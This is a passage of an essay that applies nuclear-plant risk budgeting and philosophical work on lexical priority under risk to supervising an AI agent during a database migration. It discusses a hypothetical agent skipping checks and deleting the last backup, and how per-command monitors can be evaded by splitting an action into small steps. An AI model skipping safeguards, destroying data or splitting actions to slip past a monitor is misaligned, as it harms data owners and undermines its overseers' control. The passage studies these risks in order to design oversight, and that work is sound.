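The NRC approved the method behind the scheme in 2007. The industry's standard version let a plant keep running for an extended time under certain conditions after losing an entire safety function, if the calculated risk was low enough. In November 2016 the NRC stopped accepting applications based on that version, and its *Issues with Technical Specifications Task Force Traveler TSTF-505, Revision 1* (2016) explains why.

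One of the NRC's examples was the loss of both diesel generators. The standard rules give the operator two hours before it must begin a shutdown. Under the scheme, the operator could have deliberately taken both generators out of service for up to 30 days, depending on the risk estimate. The NRC did not object to the general idea and still expected it to reduce disturbances at plants, but it was concerned about *defence in depth*, the principle that safety should never rest on a single layer of protection, however reliable.

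In 2017, the industry's Technical Specifications Task Force (TSTF) drafted a reply that listed more than two dozen actions to exclude for each reactor type, most because they involved a lost function or went beyond the scheme's scope. The revised 2018 version forbids extended deadlines once a system can no longer do its job, so a plant may use the budget when one of two pumps is out but not when both are.

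This acts as a veto alongside a scalar budget, and it can distinguish between situations with the same score. In the invented plant, losing both diesels gives a yearly risk of 500 in a million, and so does losing one diesel and the steam pump. The budget would allow 7.3 days for either. The veto rules out losing both diesels, because the plant would then have no emergency power of its own, but it allows losing one diesel and the steam pump, because the other diesel still works.

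If the model were perfect, this difference would make no sense. The best defence of the veto is that the model may have left out other equipment that needs emergency power, and such omissions matter most when no emergency power is available. The veto is a small burden if operators rarely need to run without any emergency power.

The veto requires a clear definition of a lost function. The NRC noted that the loss of both diesels might not count as one, because power could still come from outside the plant. This ambiguity had hardly mattered when it changed the deadline from one hour to two, but it became very important once it could change the deadline to 30 days. The veto also isn't universal. Southern Nuclear, which operates the Vogtle plant in Georgia, continued to seek limited extensions for lost functions, and NRC inspectors still have instructions for plants whose rules include them.

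### Failures with a shared cause

The invented plant's machines fail independently, but real ones may not. If contaminated fuel breaks one diesel, the other may have the same fuel and break too. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*.

The correct charge depends on why a machine is out as well as which machine it is. Suppose one diesel breaks down, and the breakdown raises the other's chance of failing from 5% to 25%. The yearly chance of core damage with one diesel out is then 125 in a million instead of 25, and the operator must take precautions after 3 days instead of 15. If the operator had taken the first diesel out for routine maintenance, there would be no reason to suspect the other.

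Under the NRC's rules, an operator who hasn't finished checking for a shared cause by the standard deadline can either put the higher probability into the calculation or leave the probability unchanged and take extra precautions to protect the remaining equipment. The second option is practical because nobody may know whether the right figure is 10% or 50%, but the recorded charge can then be too low.

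An AI agent's deviations can also share a cause. If the migration agent skipped a check because it misread its instructions, it may skip every later check for the same reason, and the operator should raise the charge to reflect that. The operator can infer little about the other checks if the agent skipped one because a command timed out.

### When the total returns to zero

A running total needs a rule for when to reset to zero. Weglian compares these totals to tanks and mentions emptying them either every week or whenever the risk has fallen close enough to normal. Either rule alone would let a plant use nearly the whole allowance again and again. An operator who kept the added risk just under 1 in a million each week would never have to take precautions, but would add almost 52 in a million over a year.

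The NRC closes this gap by limiting the yearly total. Inspectors following its *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2026) check that a plant adds up the risk from all its extended deadlines over 52 weeks. This total must stay below 10 in a million a year, which is also the limit for a single repair. A plant that comes close to the limit with one repair can therefore add almost no more risk from extended deadlines for the rest of the year.

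In Jia and colleagues' software, the kind of evidence determines whether a conversation's danger score fades. The software multiplies the score by 0.7 at each new turn, so a weak signal soon fades. But if the user has referred to something that doesn't exist, claimed to be running a test or cited a false approval code, the score never fades during that session, so an attacker can't wait for it to drop.

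Whether a total can be reset also depends on whether the danger has passed. Once a diesel is working again, the extra danger from its absence is over, so the total for that repair can start again. After a skipped check, the export may still be faulty a month later, so the charge should remain until someone has done the check or shown that the export is sound.

### How well the scheme has worked

As with rocket launches, the limits are too low for a record without accidents to confirm them. If 60 reactors had each used the full yearly allowance for ten years, the expected number of core damage accidents from the extended deadlines would be only 0.006.

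Weglian reports that equipment became more reliable and unplanned shutdowns fell after US plants began assessing the risk of doing maintenance while they were running. These improvements are encouraging, but they mostly reflect an older and broader maintenance rule, and they are evidence of better performance more than of accurate risk figures.

Better evidence comes from visits to eight plants that use risk models for regulatory decisions, which the NRC describes in the May 2026 edition of its inspection procedure. It found that plants generally kept their models accurate enough. It also found some gaps:

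- One plant had changed its drains so that two pump rooms shared one. The flood model left out the possible failure of the valves that were supposed to keep water out of the second room.
- Another plant had two extra diesel generators that could normally supply power only if both were running. The model assumed that one was enough and left out the chance that staff would fail to override the controls.
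- A third plant's latest update used performance data that ended in January 2016, and the plant hadn't checked how this affected its repair deadlines.

The visits were voluntary, and the NRC treated these as potential issues, not violations. But the first two are missing interactions, which are exactly what the model is meant to capture. Under the May edition, two of each year's inspection samples should include a deeper review of how a plant maintains its model. The September edition only recommends such reviews for selected samples. That seems a poor place to save effort, because every deadline in the scheme depends on the model.

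### What an AI agent lacks

A supervisor could charge an AI agent in the same way as a reactor:

charge for a deviation = expected loss of the whole run with it − expected loss without it

In the migration, skipping the check costs $120 while the backup exists, and deleting the backup afterwards costs another $880. If the agent deletes the backup first, the deletion costs $400 and skipping the check then costs $600. The total is $1,000 either way, so the agent gains nothing by changing the order.

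The formula needs a model that can estimate the expected loss for any combination of deviations, and operators of AI agents rarely have one. Twelve steps that an agent can either perform or skip give 4,096 combinations. Reactor engineers also start with a fixed list of equipment and records of how often each item fails. An agent that can write its own commands may do something that isn't on any list, and a new version may fail differently from the old one.

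Jia and colleagues offer a partial substitute. Before a language model reviews a step, their software retrieves up to two earlier steps, including one that looks likely to combine with the current step because both involve the same customer, account or document. This can reveal a connection, but it doesn't estimate how much worse the two steps are together than separately.

An operator without a full model can still use the reactor veto. The operator needs a list of what each safeguard protects and a rule that the agent may never remove the last safeguard protecting something, but doesn't need to estimate probabilities. In this run, the old backup and the check on the export both protected customer records. Once the agent had skipped the check, the supervising software would have blocked it from deleting the backup, however many points were left.

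Making the list takes some care because a change of goal can also remove a safeguard. Once the agent decides to move only active customers, the new database won't contain the other 40,000 customers' records. Deleting the old backup could then leave those records only in the old database, which the company plans to retire.

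## Does lexical priority survive small probabilities?

The software can apply a rule against removing the last safeguard without estimating probabilities, because it can check which safeguards are left. Many threats to irreplaceable data are harder to detect. A copying command may overwrite the wrong file, and a restart may damage a disk, so nearly every step of the database migration carries some small chance of an irreversible effect. An operator who gives irreversible effects lexical priority has to decide how much weight to give these small chances.

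### The two skiers

The same problem arises for *absolutist* moral theories, which hold that some acts are wrong however much good they would do. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that such theories fail under uncertainty. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, retells their main example. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. The marksman ought to shoot a skier who is doing this on purpose and must never kill an innocent one, but can't tell whether either skier is innocent.

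The argument runs as follows:

1. An absolutist needs a rule for acts that have some probability *p* of being forbidden.
2. If the rule forbids every act with *p* above 0, it forbids almost everything, because almost nothing is certain.
3. If it forbids only acts with *p* equal to 1, it forbids almost nothing, for the same reason.
4. If it forbids acts with *p* above some threshold in between, it can require each of two acts and forbid doing both. With a threshold of 10% and a 9% chance that each skier is innocent, the marksman ought to shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of the two is innocent is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%.
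5. No acceptable rule requires each of two independent acts and forbids the pair.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the argument to every theory that ranks one kind of reason above any amount of another. Suppose a donor with $20,000 thinks that one artistic masterpiece is worth more than any amount of poverty relief. Two artists need $10,000 each, and each has a chance just below the threshold of producing a masterpiece. Either gift alone is a mistake, because the money would do more good for the poor. But together the gifts raise the chance of a masterpiece above the threshold, so the donor ought to make both.

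### Counting every chance

If a veto covers every chance of losing data, the migration agent has no permitted action, not even waiting, since the old disk could fail in the meantime. With a lexical ranking, the agent can still choose a plan, but it can never stop reducing the chance of loss.

Suppose each copy of the database has a 1% chance of failing this year, independently of the others. A copy costs $50, and losing all of them would cost $20,000.

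| Copies | Chance of losing all of them | Expected loss that the last copy avoids |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | – |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | $198 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | $1.98 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | $0.02 |

An operator who compares expected losses would stop at two copies. Under the ranking, the agent keeps buying copies until the money runs out, because any reduction in the chance of losing the data outranks any saving. Huemer's donor is in the same position if every chance counts, since a little more money for art schools always makes another masterpiece slightly more likely.

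One way to resist premise 2 is to forbid only things that the software can determine with certainty, such as whether the agent has issued a delete command. Huemer discusses a similar move in ethics, forbidding only intentional harm, on the theory that people know their own intentions even when they can't foresee the results. He replies that uncertainty remains, because someone can intend to harm a particular person without knowing whether that person is innocent. Similarly, in the backup case, the software can determine that the command deletes a file but may not be able to determine whether the file is the last copy. A veto on all delete commands would avoid this uncertainty but would also ban routine cleaning.

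Premise 3 is harder to reject. If only guaranteed losses had priority, a command with a 99% chance of destroying the last copy could go ahead whenever it saved enough money.

### Five hundred steps at 0.5%

Now suppose the veto covers only steps with more than a 1% chance of permanent data loss, and a long migration has 500 steps with a 0.5% chance each. Every step passes. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one permanent loss is

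1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

The total already exceeds 1% at the third step, and by the hundredth it is 39%.

Premise 5 covers only acts that are each acceptable whether or not the other takes place. Huemer adds this restriction because sensible acts can combine badly. In his example, a technician can defuse a bomb by cutting either of two wires, but the bomb explodes if someone cuts both. Cutting the red wire isn't acceptable once someone has cut the blue one, so the bomb is no counterexample. The restriction also excludes skipping the check and deleting the backup, since each makes the other worse. The premise still applies to the 500 steps, because each has the same 0.5% chance whatever happens at the others.

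### A threshold for the whole course of action

The obvious reply is to apply the threshold to all the agent's actions combined. The marksman may then shoot either skier but not both, just as an $800 budget covers either of two $600 purchases but not both. In the migration, a 1% limit on the whole run allows only two steps that each carry a 0.5% risk of permanent loss. If all 500 steps are necessary and equally risky, each may carry a risk of at most 0.002%, which is 250 times lower than 0.5%.

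Huemer objects that applying the threshold to a whole sequence of acts would abolish criminal courts. Suppose the threshold for punishing an innocent person is 1%, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousand times smaller, at 1 in 100,000. After a million convictions, the chance that at least one innocent person has been punished is above 99.99%. It is also unclear whose acts belong to the sequence. If every court's convictions count, each new trial needs stronger evidence than the last. If only a juror's own convictions count and the threshold is 5%, a juror who once convicted a defendant with a 4% chance of innocence may now need to be 99% sure, while a new juror needs to be only 95% sure.

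The complaint about jurors matters less for software. Defendants have a claim to equal treatment, but no one is wronged when one agent has less allowance left than another, and Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's purchasing agents already share a ledger. It is still unclear where a sequence begins and ends. If the limit is 1% per run and the company starts one run every working day, the chance of a permanent loss over 250 days is again about 92%. The operator has to choose a period and a group of agents, as the reactor rules do with their 52-week total, and lexical priority does not help with that choice.

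A threshold on whole courses of action can also rule out every option. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, describes a version by the philosopher Patrick Hawley, who would first eliminate the options whose risk is above the threshold and then choose among the rest. Lee-Stronach applies it to a doctor with 30 patients, each of whom has a 90% chance of responding to drug A and a 10% chance of responding to drug B. The wrong drug is harmful. Giving everyone drug A has a 96% chance of harming somebody, so even a lax threshold of 95% eliminates it. Giving everyone drug B is worse, and any mixture gives some patients the drug that is more likely to harm them, which the doctor's rules also forbid. The doctor has no permissible option left, even though giving everyone drug A is clearly the best treatment.

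Lee-Stronach attributes the problem to rules that forbid an act because of its own risk, regardless of the alternatives. Suppose the old disk will certainly fail tonight, and copying the data off it has a 2% chance of destroying the data. A rule that vetoes any act with more than a 1% risk would forbid copying, so the data would certainly be lost. A ranking of the two options would put copying first. A threshold for a course of action therefore needs an exception for cases where stopping is riskier than continuing.

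### Thresholds for each person or each choice

Lee-Stronach also discusses a reply by Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch, who apply the threshold to each person at risk. The marksman may shoot both skiers because neither skier's chance of being wrongly killed is above the threshold, and no one bears the combined risk. This avoids the contradiction as long as different acts endanger different people. If one patient receives three treatments whose individual risks are each within the threshold, the combined risk to that patient may still exceed it.

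It also makes the number of victims irrelevant. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by destroying one of ten cities at random. With a threshold of 10% per person, only the second option is permissible, because each of the ten million inhabitants has exactly a 10% chance of dying. In the migration, a limit of 10% per customer would let an agent erase the records of a random tenth of all customers. The FAA avoids this result for rocket launches by limiting the total risk as well as the risk to each individual.

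Tarsney defends applying the risk threshold to each single choice instead. A combination of acts then has no threshold of its own, so if each shot is permissible, both are. Tarsney acknowledges a drawback. Suppose someone has a thousand buttons, each of which saves ten people but has a 1% chance of killing an innocent person. Pressing any one of them is permissible, so pressing all thousand is too, although the chance of killing at least one innocent person is then about 99.996%. If the only option is a master button with the same effect as pressing all thousand, pressing it is a single choice with a 99.996% risk, and the threshold forbids it.

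Tarsney considers this distinction the least implausible one an absolutist can draw. If an operator's software checks one command at a time, the distinction again allows a large action to pass when it is split into small ones.

Tarsney does answer another complaint about thresholds, that any particular figure is arbitrary. Suppose that keeping a promise ranks above every pleasure, and breaking one ranks below every disappointment. You may have promised to help a friend paint her house, but you would rather go to a game. If the chance that you promised is at least 50%, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. Nobody who prefers better outcomes could then choose the game. At 49% this is no longer true, because the game has a 51% chance of being at least as good as a pleasant afternoon out, and painting has only a 49%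 chance.

A threshold of 50% is principled but far too high for the only copy of a database. Tarsney treats it as a minimum that stricter rules could build on, and admits that a judge shouldn't accept a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person. The calculation also relies on ranking a kept promise above every pleasure. If keeping the backup just leaves things as they were, the same calculation gives no threshold below certainty.

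### Ignoring small chances

Lee-Stronach's proposal keeps the ranking but removes very unlikely possibilities before applying it. For example, an official who ranks public safety above passengers' satisfaction is considering a higher speed limit. Raising the limit has a 0.1% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm, and keeping it has a 45% chance of causing 2 units. The expected harms are 1 unit and 0.9 units, so the ranking favours the old limit, however many passengers would enjoy the new one. Under Lee-Stronach's proposal, the official ignores any possibility that is less than 1/99 as likely as the most likely one. That rules out the 0.1% chance of harm, so the official raises the limit.

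Lee-Stronach would set this cut-off at the level that leads to the best decisions overall, given people's limited time and attention. This is a sensible way to treat far-fetched possibilities, but in the example, the ignored possibility accounted for all of the expected harm from raising the limit, and rare disasters are the main reason to give irreversible effects priority. An operator following this rule would also ignore each of the 500 steps at 0.5%.

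Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, points out that the result depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. Suppose a pile of ten million painkillers contains ten poisoned pills, and the rule lets people ignore chances below 1 in 5 million. The chance of handing a friend a poisoned pill is 1 in a million, which is too high to ignore. But the chance of handing over any particular poisoned pill is 1 in 10 million, so someone who considers each poisoned pill separately can ignore all ten. An agent could likewise split a 2% chance of losing the data into ten possible faults at 0.2% each.

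Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that would be abnormal, meaning they would need a special explanation, rather than those that are merely improbable. A fatal crash on a short drive with a sober driver and a sound car would need such an explanation, so the agent can ignore it. Picking a poisoned pill from a pile that contains some would not, so the agent cannot ignore that risk, however finely they divide the pile. This closes the loophole, but whether a risk counts no longer depends on its frequency. A documented fault that occurs at random once in ten million commands may need no special explanation either, in which case the agent would have to give it full priority. Abnormality is also much harder to measure than a failure rate.

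### Putting a ceiling on lesser losses

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, defend absolutism with ordinary expected utility, the average value of an option's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. As Smith explains it, each additional minor loss, such as a headache, counts for less than the one before, and their total never reaches a fixed ceiling, while a death counts for at least as much as that ceiling. No number of headaches can outweigh a certain death, but enough headaches can outweigh a small chance of death. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn, in *Absolutism and its Limits*, examine the same idea as an alternative to infinite weights, which they consider untenable under risk.

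For the migration, suppose losing the only copy of the database counts as 1,000 points and saving *x* dollars counts as

1,000 × *x* / (*x* + 100,000)

| Saving | Points | Highest acceptable chance of losing the data |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 | 0.1% |
| $1,000 | 9.9 | 0.99% |
| $100,000 | 500 | 50% |
| $1 million | 909 | 91% |

No saving justifies a loss that is certain, and a small chance of loss no longer stops the agent from acting. But almost nothing is certain, so the priority has little effect in practice, and a large enough saving justifies a 91% chance of disaster. The points also reintroduce an exchange rate between dollars and lost data.

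Steps that are each worth taking can still add up to an expected net loss. If each of the 500 steps saves $1,000, each is worth taking on its own, because it gains 9.9 points for an expected loss of 5. Together they save $500,000, which gains 833 points for an expected loss of 918. Smith also objects that the approach values people unequally, since the thousandth person's headache counts for less than the first person's.

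### Safety first over a fixed horizon

Shakerinava and colleagues formalise the strict rule for automated planning in an axiom they call Safety First, under which any chance of an unsafe outcome, however small, makes a plan worse than every plan with no such chance. They prove that this axiom, together with standard assumptions about consistent preferences, leads to a ranking by two numbers. The agent first maximises the probability of staying safe until the end of the run, and compares expected rewards only when two plans tie on that probability.

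They give up *continuity*, the assumption that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. An operator can test this by asking whether there is any chance of losing the backup, even one in a billion, that they would accept to save $10,000. If there is, the operator's preferences don't satisfy Safety First.

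In their example, the agent has four moves. Each move out of a green, red or blue state has a 10% chance of ending in disaster, while the grey states are safe and provide the reward. Suppose the coloured states lie in a row in that order, with a grey state at each end. The agent can stay in either grey state, and the right-hand one has the larger reward.

| Start | Chance of staying safe going left | Chance of staying safe going right | Choice |
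|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.9 = 90% | 0.9³ = 73% | left |
| Red | 0.9² = 81% | 0.9² = 81% | right, for the larger reward |

No reward on the right is large enough to change the agent's choice from the green state. But with only one move left, both directions from green have a 90% chance of staying safe, so an agent that looks one move ahead has no reason to head for the nearer grey state.

The time horizon can reverse a decision. Suppose the old server has a 0.5% chance each day of permanently destroying the data, while moving the data carries a one-time 3% chance of doing so and no risk afterwards.

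| Horizon | Chance of loss if the data stays | Chance of loss if it moves | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 2.96% | 3% | stay |
| 7 days | 3.45% | 3% | move |
| 365 days | 84% | 3% | move |

These choices would be the same whether moving cost a dollar or a million dollars. An agent that looks six days ahead and makes a new plan every morning will stay put every time, and after a year there is an 84% chance that the data is gone. A very long horizon causes a different problem. If every available step has at least some fixed chance of disaster, all plans are certain to fail eventually. Because the formula gives an unsafe run no credit for reward, every plan ties on both numbers, and the ranking can't distinguish a careful agent from a reckless one.

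The method has an advantage over separate limits on average totals. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, under a condition similar to discounting future rewards, a single plan without randomness is best from every starting point, whereas limits on averages may require the agent to choose at random. They also acknowledge that the method suits only goals that can't be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice.

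### The budget inside the lexical design

An operator who wants neither paralysis nor a 92% chance of loss needs a threshold above zero that applies to a whole course of action. Let δ be the highest acceptable chance of an irreversible loss over that course, and let each *p* be the chance at one step, given what has already happened. The agent may continue as long as

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₜ) ≥ 1 − δ

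Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each step has a charge of −ln(1 − p), and the charges can total at most −ln(1 − δ). If δ is 1%, the budget is 0.01005. A step with a 0.5% chance uses 0.00501, so two such steps fit and a third doesn't. For small chances, the charge is almost equal to *p*. By the union bound, an operator who adds the probabilities instead will never be too lenient.

The lexical design therefore contains a cumulative budget, with a limit and a running total. Its charges are on a ratio scale and don't have to be converted to dollars, but they still require exchange rates among irreversible effects. If a single 1% limit covers both a destroyed backup and a leaked customer file, the operator is treating the two as equally bad. An operator who doesn't consider them equally bad needs a separate limit for each.

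Like slack in a ranking, this risk budget lets the agent use the whole allowance to save one cent. Huemer's alternative to lexical priority can address this by giving every reason a finite weight *W* and counting a chance *p* of violating it as *p* × *W*. A scalar budget already deducts this expected loss. A step with a 0.5% chance of a $20,000 loss would use $100 of the dollar budget and half of the 1% risk budget, and it would have to fit within both.

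Knowing the probabilities is the hardest part. To show with 95% confidence that a step causes a permanent loss less than 0.002% of the time, the operator would need about 150,000 trials without a failure. Making the losses reversible is usually easier. If the agent first copies the data somewhere none of the 500 steps can touch, and the copy has an independent 1% chance of being unusable, the chance of permanent loss falls from 92% to 0.92%.
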